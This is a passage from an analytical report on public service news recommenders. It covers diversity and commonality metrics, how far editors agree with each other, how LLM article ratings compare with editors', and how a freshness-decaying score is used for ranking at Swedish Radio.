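The researchers tested it on click records from Globo, a Brazilian media company, and the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. On the Brazilian data, changing λ from 0 to −1 raised the divergence between the recommended frames and the reader's usual ones from 0.69 to 0.78. But the chance that the software ranked an article the reader had clicked above one they had ignored fell from 78% to 67%. Setting λ to −0.4 produced about 70% of the gain in divergence with a quarter of the loss in accuracy, which suggests that an editor can add a good deal of variety before losing many clicks.

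The effect was smaller on the Danish data, partly because Danish readers had already met 11.8 of the 15 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for Brazilian readers. At the strongest setting, the software showed Danish readers 0.2 frames they had never clicked before, compared with 1.8 for Brazilian readers. Setting λ to +1 should have favoured familiar frames, but on the Danish data the recommended frames differed more from the readers' past ones than at 0 (a divergence of 0.66 against 0.63). The frames recommended at +1 also differed most from the overall mix of frames in the dataset.

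The frame labels are unreliable, however. On 300 Portuguese articles that people had labelled, the software identified the main frame correctly only 53% of the time. It did especially badly on morality, fairness and equality, and quality of life. Yet it assigned the first two labels to about half of the Danish articles, and quality of life was the most common label in the Brazilian data. The experiment shows that an editor can change the mix of labels by adjusting a setting, but it is much less certain that readers would have found more interpretations of the news in the result.

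Even with perfect labels, varying the frames could reduce the variety of views. Frames are partly tied to topics, so the software that varied the frames also varied the topics. A reader who follows migration might get a crime story and a health story instead of different views on migration. Dattawad and colleagues suggest adding a control that holds the topic constant.

Researchers also use the same names for different things. In 2020, "alternative voices" referred to people from minorities, but in *Democratizing News Recommenders* it means how far the frames on offer differ from those in the user's history. A broadcaster could report excellent results under the new definition without quoting anyone from a minority.

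### What readers have in common

A personalised news site can give each reader a varied list of stories and still leave the public with little news in common. Suppose every reader receives ten stories on ten subjects, but shares few of those stories with other readers. They would find it hard to start a conversation about yesterday's news. Fragmentation measures this lack of overlap between readers' lists.

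To calculate fragmentation for two readers, the software works out what share of stories their lists have in common in the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on. If one list begins a, b, c and the other a, c, d, the shares are 1, ½ and ⅔. The overall overlap is an average of these shares that gives the most weight to the top places, and fragmentation is 1 minus that overlap. Articles about the same event count as the same story, which would suit AEP. For example, a Finn who reads Yle's report on a summit and a Portuguese reader who gets RTP's have a story in common. A site with 100,000 readers has nearly five billion pairs to compare, so it would have to use a sample.

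Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, took universality, the public service duty to reach everyone, as the starting point for another measure. They designed it for films, music and books, on any service and not only those of public broadcasters. Editors first choose categories that deserve wider attention, such as films by women. The software then estimates each user's familiarity with a category, meaning the share of its items that the user has probably seen, allowing for the fact that many people stop before the end of a list. Commonality is the product of everyone's familiarity:

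C = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Commonality multiplies together the share of a category that each reader sees. If four readers each see five of the ten stories in a category about linguistic minorities, commonality is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. If three of them see six stories and the fourth sees two, it falls to 0.043. If two see all ten and two see none, it is 0. The average is five stories per reader in all three cases, because an average lets enthusiasts make up for people the service has failed to reach.

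That severity is deliberate, but one neglected user out of a million can reduce the score to zero, and the product of so many factors below 1 is usually too small for a computer to handle accurately. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the factors and use the results only to compare recommenders on the same set of users.

Commonality also captures less shared experience than its name suggests. If one reader sees the first five of the ten stories and another sees the last five, both have a familiarity of 0.5, but they have seen no story in common, so their fragmentation would be 1. A broadcaster could use commonality if it wants everyone to know something about minorities, but it needs to measure overlap if it wants them to know about the same events.

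In the first test, which compared more than 20 recommenders on film ratings from 6,040 people, the systems that predicted tastes best tended to have low commonality (a rank correlation of −0.45). Lists in random order had higher commonality than personalised ones in most categories. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) extended the test in *Commonality in Recommender Systems* and found correlations of −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music, so whether personalisation conflicts with shared culture depends on the material. As they added more of the editors' choices to personalised lists, commonality gradually rose and accuracy gradually fell. None of these tests used news, where a category's contents change by the hour.

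The PSA gives an article the same scores for every reader, so it avoids fragmentation by design as long as those scores alone determine the page. Once publishers rearrange YEP News for their own countries or readers set up their own feeds, people will start to see different selections, and the broadcasters would have to measure how much those selections differ.

### Why there is no standard definition

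In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) looked for common ground on what diversity means among people who seemed likely to have some. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they interviewed twelve practitioners at three Dutch public organisations that were building or considering recommenders: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. They also gave each person 15 items from the organisation's own field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five, explaining their reasons aloud. The researchers kept the instructions vague to avoid suggesting what diversity meant.

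All but one of the practitioners talked about balancing topics or categories, and ten of the twelve tried to make the five items differ from one another. Some also looked for diversity within an item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the main parties. Some considered what the user already knew, and others wanted to reflect society or correct its imbalances. One person at the library found it "really hard" to combine several aspects, because a list that is varied in one respect may be uniform in another.

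Colleagues at the same broadcaster also disagreed about diversity. The broadcaster wanted people to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to learn about people unlike themselves. A documentary about deaf students serves the first aim for a deaf viewer and the second for most hearing viewers. Several interviewees called programmes about minorities diverse in themselves, which assumes that the viewer belongs to the majority. The PSA relies on the same assumption when it gives a story the same diversity score for every reader. A story about reindeer herding adds a new voice for a reader in Lisbon, but perhaps not for a Sami reader in Kiruna.

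Practitioners sometimes wanted less diversity. The news organisation would not vary quality, and the broadcaster might keep a page to one topic to show several opinions on it. A useful definition must therefore say what should vary, what should stay the same, and how much variety is enough.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues concluded that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely and that each organisation should work out its own. Their twelve participants can't represent a profession, and nine were men and eleven were white, which matters in a study of whose voices count. The 15 items also influenced what participants thought to mention. But these limits mostly strengthen the conclusion, because if a small and fairly uniform group in one country could not agree, a wider one would probably disagree more.

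Not every definition is acceptable, however. For a shared system like the PSA, a broadcaster could state its choice in a sentence that others can check, such as "Each week, our ten leading places should feature at least eight different under-reported groups, and coverage of every major dispute should include the main opposing views." Another broadcaster may prefer different numbers, but both would know what they disagree about.

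### Does favouring some groups breach impartiality?

A broadcaster that gives extra points to stories about minorities can expect complaints that it has taken sides. The EBU's guidelines forbid journalists to please or displease any section of the audience. If a farmer from the majority population has a well that has run dry, he or she might fairly ask why an equally good story about a minority farmer should rank higher. The rubric applies that preference to all of the day's 2,000 stories.

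Part of the answer is that covering a group is different from supporting it. The rubric gives no points for sympathy, so a critical report on how a minority association spent its grants can earn as many points as an admiring portrait, provided it quotes somebody and explains the effects on the community. The 2012 declaration also commits members to serve "majorities as well as minorities". A newsroom that ignores a group for years is hardly impartial towards it, so on this view the extra points correct an existing bias.

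Some complaints concern a single article, such as an eviction story that quotes the family but not the landlord. The EBU's guideline directly addresses these complaints because it allows balance to be reached over time rather than in every item. The one-sided story is acceptable if other stories cover the landlords' difficulties and the council's case.

The guideline protects the article only if somebody checks that the other stories appeared. The PSA can't do this because it scores each article separately, and nothing in the diversity rubric would make the landlord's story more prominent. A broadcaster that relies on balance over time therefore needs to measure its whole selection over time. A month is also a fairer test than a day for small groups. If a site features ten stories a day, proportional coverage of a group that makes up 2% of the population would be one story every five days,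 or six in a month, so the group's absence on most days wouldn't show that it was underrepresented.

The right period also depends on how people use the service. Someone who listens to the same station every morning will probably hear both sides of a dispute within a fortnight, but someone who follows a link to one article may never see the reply. Balance that arrives after an election also comes too late to help voters. The EBU sets a stricter standard for links to outside sites about a particular theme or ideology, where broadcasters must provide all the relevant differing views. A recommender that places opposing articles next to each other would satisfy that rule without depending on readers to come back.

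The complaint is strongest when the preference is permanent. If the extra points exist to correct neglect, they should shrink as the neglect does, but the rubric awards them whether a group appeared in no stories last month or in fifty. Suppose stories about one well-organised minority fill the leading places every week, while another group gets none. The scores would still favour both equally. An editor who could see the month's count for each group would have a reason to hold back the next story about the first group and commission one about the second, and could explain that decision to the farmer with the dry well.

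## Test the ratings: editors against each other, language models against editors

Even with careful rubrics, scores can depend mainly on who assigns them. Before a broadcaster lets a language model rate 2,000 stories a day, it needs to know how closely its own editors agree, because a model can't match a standard that the editors don't share. The EBU measured this agreement in a study that Mel and Noir published in June 2025, and it also compared the editors with eight language models. Those models are now old, so later research has to show whether newer ones would do better.

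### Thirty articles, 27 editors and eight models

Mel and Noir picked 30 articles at random from the AEP exchange. They came from various broadcasters and varied in topic and language. The study used English translations that people had checked. Thirty experienced editors from AEP newsrooms agreed to rate the articles. After a briefing, each editor was supposed to work alone with the short guides and score every article from 0 to 5 on all four criteria.

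Twenty-seven editors took part, and the overall completion rate was 68.9%. A core group rated nearly everything, but one editor rated only three articles and another left a single rating. The paper reports over 4,000 individual ratings, but the editors alone can't have produced that many, since even 30 people rating 30 articles on four criteria would give at most 3,600. The diversity scores allow a better estimate, because 293 of them were zeros and these made up 55.1% of the total. That implies about 532 diversity ratings, or roughly 18 per article.

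The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral NeMo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2. They used the longer guides to score one criterion at a time, and reasoned before scoring. The prompts included no editor-scored articles as examples.

### How closely the editors agreed

Suppose every editor scores every article for depth. The scores will vary partly because some articles really are deeper than others (call this variation A), partly because some editors are stricter than others (R), and partly because of everything else, such as one editor's particular dislike of one article (E). The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from the articles. For the scores of a single editor, it is

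ICC of one editor = A ÷ (A + R + E)

If a newsroom averages the scores of k editors, strict and lenient ones partly cancel out, and so do individual quirks:

ICC of an average = A ÷ [A + (R + E)/k]

Mel and Noir report the ICC of the editors' average rating. They follow a convention that calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. By that standard, the editors' reliability was excellent for in-depth analysis (0.942), good for cross-border relevance (0.891) and diversity (0.791), and moderate for forward-looking content (0.747).

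These figures describe the panel as a whole. Individual editors often disagreed, and their scores for an article typically spread over about two points. One lenient editor averaged 3.7 for cross-border relevance and 3.2 for diversity, while a strict colleague averaged 0.18 for diversity. Even with the same guide, two such editors might rarely agree on whether a story deserves a 3.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which links the reliability of an average to that of its parts, gives an estimate for one editor:

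r₁ = rₖ ÷ [k − (k − 1)rₖ]

Here rₖ is the ICC of the averaged ratings of k editors, and r₁ is the ICC of one editor's ratings. The paper doesn't report k. The calculation needs a score from every rater for every article, so Mel and Noir dropped raters who had not completed a minimum set of articles for a criterion, and the number left may differ between criteria. The table therefore shows the result assuming 20 editors and assuming 10.

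| Criterion | Panel average, as reported | One editor, if the panel had 20 | One editor, if the panel had 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Forward-looking content | 0.747 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The forward-looking row shows how averaging ratings from a large panel can produce a fairly reliable score even when individual ratings are unreliable. For every unit of variation that comes from the articles, one editor's scores contain about 6.8 units from other causes. Averaging the scores of 20 editors cuts the 6.8 to 0.34, so the articles account for 1 ÷ 1.34, or about 0.747, of the variation in the average.

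The formula printed in the paper also differs slightly from the standard one, which is

ICC(2,k) = (Mₐ − Mₑ) ÷ [Mₐ + (Mᵣ − Mₑ)/n]

In this formula, Mₐ measures the variation between articles, Mᵣ the variation between raters, and Mₑ the remaining variation, and n is the number of articles. The paper's version has an extra term, Mₑ(k − 1)/n, inside the square brackets, which would lower the results. With 20 equally strict raters, for example, 0.747 would become about 0.64. But Mel and Noir calculated their figures with a standard software package, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

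### What this means for one editor at a desk

Newsrooms rarely have 20 people to score a story, and at most desks one editor decides. If the panel had 20 members, only 13% of the variation in a single editor's forward-looking scores would reflect differences between the articles. Two editors who separately compared the same two stories would put them in the same order about 54% of the time on this measure and about 65% on depth, compared with 50% by chance. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, which they don't. They may also be somewhat too low, because a strict editor and a lenient one can still agree on which story is better.

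Under the same assumption, a desk would need to average the scores of four editors for depth, eight for cross-border relevance, 16 for diversity and 21 for forward-looking content to reach a reliability of 0.75. If the panel had only ten members, about half as many editors would be enough. Either way, a single editor's score is usable for depth but a poor measure of the other three criteria.

The choice of articles also affects reliability. A random sample contains both short news items and long investigations, which editors can easily tell apart. They would find it harder to rank 20 candidates that had all passed a cut-off for depth. If real differences in depth on that shortlist produced only a quarter as much variation, one editor's reliability would fall from 0.45 to about 0.17.

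This is partly an argument for the PSA, because a model that reproduced the panel's average judgment would give a lone editor something one person can't supply. It is also a reason for YEP News to be careful when it uses editors' corrections to improve the PSA. A single correction to a forward-looking score may show little more than that the editor is strict. The developers would do better to wait until several editors have changed the same point in the same direction.

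Newsrooms should be able to remove some of the disagreement. If one editor always scores two points lower than another, a newsroom can subtract each editor's average before comparing their scores, or let them discuss a few articles together. Practice can also help. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two people looked for seven frames in news coverage, such as epidemic preparedness, and compared their labels. Their agreement averaged 0.57 in the first round and 0.84 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The EBU's editors were briefed but did not do a second round.

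### Comparing top fives

Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores for each article and listed the five best. They made a similar list for each model and used two measures to compare it with the editors' list.

Precision@5 is the number of articles that the two lists share, divided by five. The order doesn't matter.

NDCG@5 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does take account of order. It takes the editors' average score for each article on the model's list, divides the score by log₂(i + 1) for an article in place i, and adds up the results. The first article therefore counts in full, the second for 63% of its score and the fifth for 39%. The total is then compared with that of the best possible list:

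NDCG@5 = total for the model's list ÷ total for the best possible list

Suppose the editors' five favourites have average scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. The best possible discounted total is 9.56. A model that picks the same articles in reverse order gets 8.13, so its NDCG@5 is 8.13/9.56, or 0.85. A model that picks five mediocre articles, each averaging 1.5, still gets 0.46. A value near 0.5 may therefore mean very little, and the paper doesn't report what a random list would score.

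| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | Precision@5, as reported | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.950 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.75 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.907 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.40 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.812 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.655 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.40 | 0.512 |

The 0.75 for the two best models must be a mistake, because a share of five articles can only be a multiple of 0.2. In the paper's lists, both models found four of the editors' five articles, a share of 0.80.

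Luck can explain some of these results but not the best ones. Five articles drawn at random from the 30 would include 0.83 of the editors' choices on average. They would include two or more 18% of the time, three or more 2.2% of the time, and four or more 0.09% of the time. Even with eight random lists, the chance that at least one would reach four matches is less than 1%. A random list would fairly often do as well as the three models with two matches, but Qwen and Mistral NeMo must have selected for something that the editors also valued.

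The study can't establish which model is best. One different article changes a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, and Mistral NeMo scored far higher than the larger Mistral Large. The editors' list is uncertain as well. Article 28 is in six of the eight models' lists but not in the editors'. Perhaps the models share a bias toward something in it, or perhaps it ranked sixth among the editors by a few hundredths of a point and a slightly different panel would have included it.

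The lists also combine the criteria, so they don't show whether a model could pick out the five most forward-looking stories. For the separate criteria, Mel and Noir mostly rely on graphs of the scores. The models followed the editors most closely on depth, though they sometimes overrated short or simply structured articles. They did worst on the criteria that the editors agreed on least. They tended to be stricter than the editors on diversity, and some consistently gave low scores for forward-looking content.

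The results don't include a comparison between the models and individual editors. A model whose top five shares three articles with the panel's list would improve on current practice if a single editor's list typically shared only two, but it would be a poor substitute if an editor's list typically shared four. Researchers could measure this by comparing each editor's list with one based on the other editors' average ratings. They wouldn't need a new trial, because the EBU has published the anonymised ratings.

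### Agreement without reading

Mel and Noir consider it promising that both editors and models gave many zeros. The most common score for diversity was 0 among the editors and nearly all the models. But a program that always answered 0 would match 55% of the editors' individual scores for diversity, 47% for forward-looking content and 39% for cross-border relevance. It would be useless for choosing stories because it would rank them all equally.

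Command R+ came close to this. Its average for forward-looking content was 0.14, or about four points over 30 articles, so it must have given nearly all of them 0. Those zeros match the editors' most common rating, but they would leave an editor selecting for forward-looking content with very few articles to choose from.

Simple agreement has the same weakness here as the Constructive Institute's accuracy figure. Researchers therefore often correct for chance with Krippendorff's alpha:

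alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. The EBU study doesn't report this score for the models and editors on any criterion, though it would be more useful than the similarity between the distributions of their ratings.

### Do newer models rate better?

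All eight models date from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. A newer model still may not match editors much better, because if editors disagree over a vague criterion, no model can agree with all of them.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on texts from 14 published political science studies. For each study they took 100 texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers answered the question for every text without discussing it. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), also answered it for every text, following the same written rules as the researchers.

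On the seven questions where the humans agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all models except Mistral 7B agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the humans' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Models also disagreed with the humans more often on texts where the humans disagreed with each other. On the seven questions with higher human agreement, models gave the same answer as one of the humans 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't.

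For one question, the researchers then wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small models got worse with the longer rules. The clearer instructions brought a much bigger gain than a newsroom could expect from swapping one recent model for another, since the medium-sized and large ones performed about equally well. For the PSA, this result suggests starting with the rubrics for diversity and forward-looking content.

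The benchmark was undemanding because the three coders had no training or practice round. Nakamura and colleagues say a trained team would probably agree more. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, a GPT model working from instructions alone averaged 0.52. This was close to the two coders' first round but well below their second, and the model scored lower than the second round on all seven frames. How a model compares with human coders therefore depends on how well the coders have prepared.

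For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Each participant saw one of several definitions of each kind. Linguistic bias, for example, could be defined as loaded words, sentences that hide who did something, or demeaning labels. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the same 300 articles under every definition.

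Changing the definition of linguistic bias moved people's average rating by up to 0.84 points, GPT-4o's by 1.47 and Claude's by 1.13. Across the four kinds of bias, the models were typically 1.3 to 4 times as sensitive to the definition as people were. Making a definition longer without changing its meaning had little effect on people or models. The length of the PSA's guides is therefore not a problem in itself. But where the guides change a definition's meaning, as when the models' guide to forward-looking content excludes "negative or repetitive" stories, the models may follow the new wording more literally than an editor would.

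The two large models in that study agreed well with each other, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, but their correlations with people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Wessel and colleagues warn that checking one model against another can therefore be falsely reassuring, because both may depart from human judgment in the same way. A small study of legal texts, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found the same pattern with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When rating how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were, the three models agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09). Each model's correlation with the human average was between 0.16 and 0.33.

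These low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the human raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of three people with a reliability of 0.09 each gives a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect rater would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, people who used the same definition reached an alpha of 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias, so the models in that study were also compared with inconsistent human ratings.

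Language models match human ratings well when many people share a clear idea of what they are rating. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models scored how partisan 250 segments of television news were. Each model's scores explained between 75% and 84% of the variation in the average human scores. GPT-4o, one of the models in the EBU study, was among the better performers.

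News value seems harder to rate. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a trial in which models searched a stream of documents for uses of AI that a reporter might want to cover. Most of the models' newsworthiness ratings were within a point of the reporter's, but the models overrated ideas that were technically new and vaguely described, and underrated concrete projects with clear effects on people's lives. The trial relied on one reporter's judgment on one beat, but the same tendency would seriously distort scores on the PSA's forward-looking criterion, where an enthusiastic report on an untested invention can already score points.

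A newsroom could use several models as an inexpensive way to flag stories on which editors may disagree. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree with one another much more on texts that people also disagree about, and they propose sending those texts to a human. The PSA, for example, might score each story with three models and show editors the stories whose scores differ by two points or more. Stories on which the models agree would still need occasional checks, as Article 28 suggests.

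### What gets lost in translation

AEP receives stories in many languages, but in the EBU study the models read everything in English. Mel and Noir acknowledge that translation may remove cultural and political nuances, especially ones that matter for diversity and cross-border relevance. For instance, a translator might replace a region's own name for its people with a neutral word, and a model could then miss that the story is about a minority.

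The best recent test found that translating documents into English did little harm to models' judgments. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, 60% of them from news outlets. Trained coders, and then several language models, judged whether each document supported a particular claim of Russian propaganda. The models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of supporting documents it finds. GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 on English translations and 0.73 on the originals. The difference was also at most 0.02 for the other models.

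However, the human coders also read the English translations, so they too would have missed anything lost in translation, and the test would not have counted it against the models. Native or fluent speakers checked the quality of the translations, which makes large losses less likely.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), most models classified Luxembourgish news comments slightly better in translation, and the best result came from GPT-5 with English versions. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), however, GPT-4o used speeches to predict how members of the European Parliament would vote, and was 84% accurate with the originals but only 76% to 78% accurate with translations. Predicting a vote may depend on small signs of reluctance or irony that translators leave out. Translation should affect a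 model's ability to count named sources less than its ability to recognise whose voice is new.

Live use also has less protection against translation errors than the study did. People had checked the study's translations, whereas YEP News uses machine translations and replaces them when journalist-verified versions are available. If the PSA scores a story soon after it arrives, nobody may have checked the translation yet. The EBU could measure the effect by scoring the same few hundred stories in the original language, in machine translation and in verified translation.

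### Answers that change between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question because its output is normally partly random. The same story might get a 3 for depth on one run and a 2 on the next. Mel and Noir say they looked into this, but their results contain no figures for it.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models do the same tasks three times with identical instructions. In one task, the models judged whether a summary of a news story or other text was consistent with the original. Llama 3.1's agreement with itself across the three runs had an alpha of only 0.33. A version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.63 and Qwen 3 reached 0.79, just under the 0.8 that researchers commonly treat as good. When the models chose the better of two conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same answer all three times in only 61% of cases.

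Switching off the randomness makes a model's ratings more consistent, because the model then always picks its most likely next word. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on the summaries, accuracy fell slightly for all three models. It also hides uncertainty, since a model that is almost equally likely to give a 2 or a 3 will now give the same rating every time. Taking the majority of three runs instead raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. With 2,000 stories a day and four criteria, three runs would mean 24,000 ratings a day instead of 8,000. A broadcaster could save money by repeating only the ratings that fall close to a cut-off.

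Unstable scores do most harm when editors use them as cut-offs, which is how the EBU wants them used. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites research showing that models are often consistent about which of two texts is better, but not about the marks they give. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers asked models to score two answers separately and then choose between them. The models often did not choose the answer they had scored higher, though leading models such as GPT-5 were more consistent. Models also became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation, which supports the order that Mel and Noir chose for the PSA.

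### Is the stated reason the real one?

Editors who open a PSA score can read the model's explanation for it, but this helps them only if the explanation reflects what influenced the score. The publisher's name or a confident tone might affect the score, while the model writes a plausible explanation about expert sources.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this by changing information that shouldn't matter. They showed five small models two summaries of the same document, both written by one language model and with the same meaning. They then labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, swapped the labels, or added an impressive but meaningless badge. Because the texts stayed the same, any change in the verdict or the explanation had to come from the labels or the badge.

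When the models had given a verdict under false labels and were then shown the correct ones, they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Even when a verdict stayed the same, they rewrote much of the explanation. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped, and it made them more vulnerable to padding and an assertive tone. This matters for the PSA, which also relies on reasoning about set criteria before a score.

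A stricter procedure worked much better. The model first had to quote the passages that supported each point, without giving a verdict. It then had to score from those quotes alone and could not change them. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the models were given the correct labels. The study used small models and summaries and reported no margins of error, so these figures may not hold for a large model and news articles. But the procedure would suit the PSA's rubrics well, because most points depend on something a model can quote.

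Newer models used as judges, such as GPT-5.5, still favour texts that display citations, according to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), and their explanations describe these texts as better supported. The researchers don't take the explanations as proof of what caused the verdicts, since a model may mention the citations and still declare a tie. In the PSA, the preference would be hard to spot because the depth rubric already awards points for named sources. A story with many named sources could also be scored too generously on "broader insights".

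The EBU could run similar tests on its own stories by changing the broadcaster's name, padding an article with repetition or making its tone more confident, and then checking whether the scores change. Editors can check the simpler criteria without waiting for the results, because whether an article names two sources doesn't depend on why the model awarded a point for them.

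## Combine the scores into a ranked selection

A newsroom can't choose which stories to publish from scores alone, even accurate ones. In spring 2024, editors shared about 41 of the roughly 2,000 stories that reached the AEP exchange each day, according to Jiménez and López Garrido. Decisions about how to use the scores can change a page as much as the scores themselves. Someone has to decide what score is high enough, how much each criterion counts, how quickly new stories replace old ones, and whether the chosen stories make a good page together.

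### Where to set the cut-off

YEP News is testing the PSA for preselection. The scores there mainly affect whether a story is included, while its visibility depends more on whether people have checked it.

A cut-off that is too high removes good stories before anyone sees them, while one that is too low wastes a minute of an editor's time on each weak story. This favours a low cut-off where editors check the results and a higher one where stories go straight to readers. Mel and Noir don't suggest a figure, and they leave the use of thresholds in recommenders to later research.

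With four criteria, the form of the rule matters as well as the number. The earlier groundwater article scored 5 for depth, 3 for cross-border relevance, 4 for looking forward and 1 for diversity. Suppose the story about the Roma family's eviction, which scored 3 for diversity, gets 4 for depth, 3 for cross-border relevance and 1 for looking forward.

| Rule for admission | Groundwater (13 points) | Eviction (11 points) |
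|---|---|---|
| At least 12 points in total | In | Out |
| At least 2 points on every criterion | Out | Out |
| At least 4 points on any one criterion | In | In |
| At least 3 points for diversity | Out | In |

Requiring a minimum score on every criterion excludes specialised stories and could leave a page almost empty, because diversity scores are so often 0. If a story only has to reach the minimum on any one criterion, specialised stories can qualify, but most would probably do so on depth, where high scores are more common. An editor who wants all four qualities on the site could instead take the ten highest-scoring stories on each criterion.

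Selecting a fixed number of stories also guarantees a full page, which setting a minimum score doesn't. On a quiet Sunday, a minimum score of 4 might admit too few stories, while a quota would fill the remaining places with weaker ones. But a quota can be hard to apply when stories tie, and each criterion has only six possible scores. If 150 stories score 5 for depth, that score can't determine which ten to select.

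### Swedish Radio's falling score

The PSA's scores take no account of age, so a page that ranked stories only by these scores could still lead with Monday's best analysis on Thursday. Swedish Radio combines editorial value and freshness in a single number. Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, described the system in 2020:

1. A reporter files the story as an audio clip, typically one to two minutes long.
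2. Before publication, an editor rates its magnitude as extraordinary, large, standard or light. "Large" covers exclusives and socially important news that concerns many people.
3. The editor then assesses its public service values. Does it come from an area or community that journalists rarely cover? Does it include unique voices of people affected? Was the reporter on location? The editor also considers strong emotions, compelling audio, and whether the story arose from dialogue with listeners.
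4. The editor gives the story a short, standard or long life span. Traffic news gets a short one and an investigation a long one.
5. Software turns these ratings into a score and sorts the playlist or web page by it.
6. The score starts to fall as soon as the story is out.

In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong public service values starts at 25 points, enough to lead on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new standard story with average values overtakes it. Zachrison doesn't say how fast scores fall or how many points each rating earns. But magnitude is the most important criterion, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024).

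To see how this works, assume that a score halves every h hours. A story that starts with s₀ points then has

s(t) = s₀ × 2^(−t/h)

points after t hours. Suppose the 25-point story goes out at 8:00 with a half-life of three hours, and a new standard story starts with 16 points. By 9:00 the first story is down to 19.8 points, so a standard story that appears then goes below it. By 10:00 it has 15.7, and a standard story that appears then takes the lead.

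The story from 9:00 never overtakes the one from 8:00, because both lose the same share of their points every hour. The order of two stories with the same life span is therefore settled when the later one appears. The time until a new story can take over is

lead = h × log₂(s₁ ÷ s₂)

where s₁ is the older story's starting score and s₂ the newer one's. Different half-lives give very different results for the same 25 and 16 points:

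| Life span | Assumed half-life | Earliest time a new 16-point story takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 hour | 8:39 |
| Standard | 3 hours | 9:56 |
| Long | 12 hours | 15:44 |

With a half-life of three hours, a story needs twice as many points to stay ahead for three more hours. Whoever sets the half-life therefore decides how much longer good journalism can stay at the top. A short half-life also favours newsrooms that publish often, even when editors rate other newsrooms' investigations highly.

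In the early results, local desks also rated most items "standard", which left the software with too little variation for a lively mix. If all stories have the same starting score and life span, the newest always has the most points, so the playlist is chronological and the ratings have no effect. A newsroom could counter this by having editors compare the day's stories with one another instead of rating each one alone. The PSA could have the same problem on diversity and forward-looking content, where zeros are so common.

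Swedish Radio also rates magnitude, which reflects how important a story is today. The PSA has no criterion for urgency. A three-sentence report that a government has fallen would probably score close to 0 on depth and diversity, so a page built only from PSA scores might miss it. YEP News partly avoids this by also using time and human judgment.

Swedish Radio can have people rate every story because the work is spread across its newsrooms. It produces 360 news clips a day, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*, and The Fix counts 33 newsrooms, so each averages about 11 clips a day. An editor at AEP would face 2,000 stories from other organisations. *Spellistejournalistik*, a dissertation based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio from 2018 to 2023, contrasts the broadcaster's use of editors' classifications with the practice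 of most commercial media, which rely heavily on audience data to automate their news flows. It also found that managers encouraged journalists to make playlist news shorter and more appealing to distracted listeners, so commercial habits can persist even when clicks don't determine the ranking.

### How much weight to give to clicks

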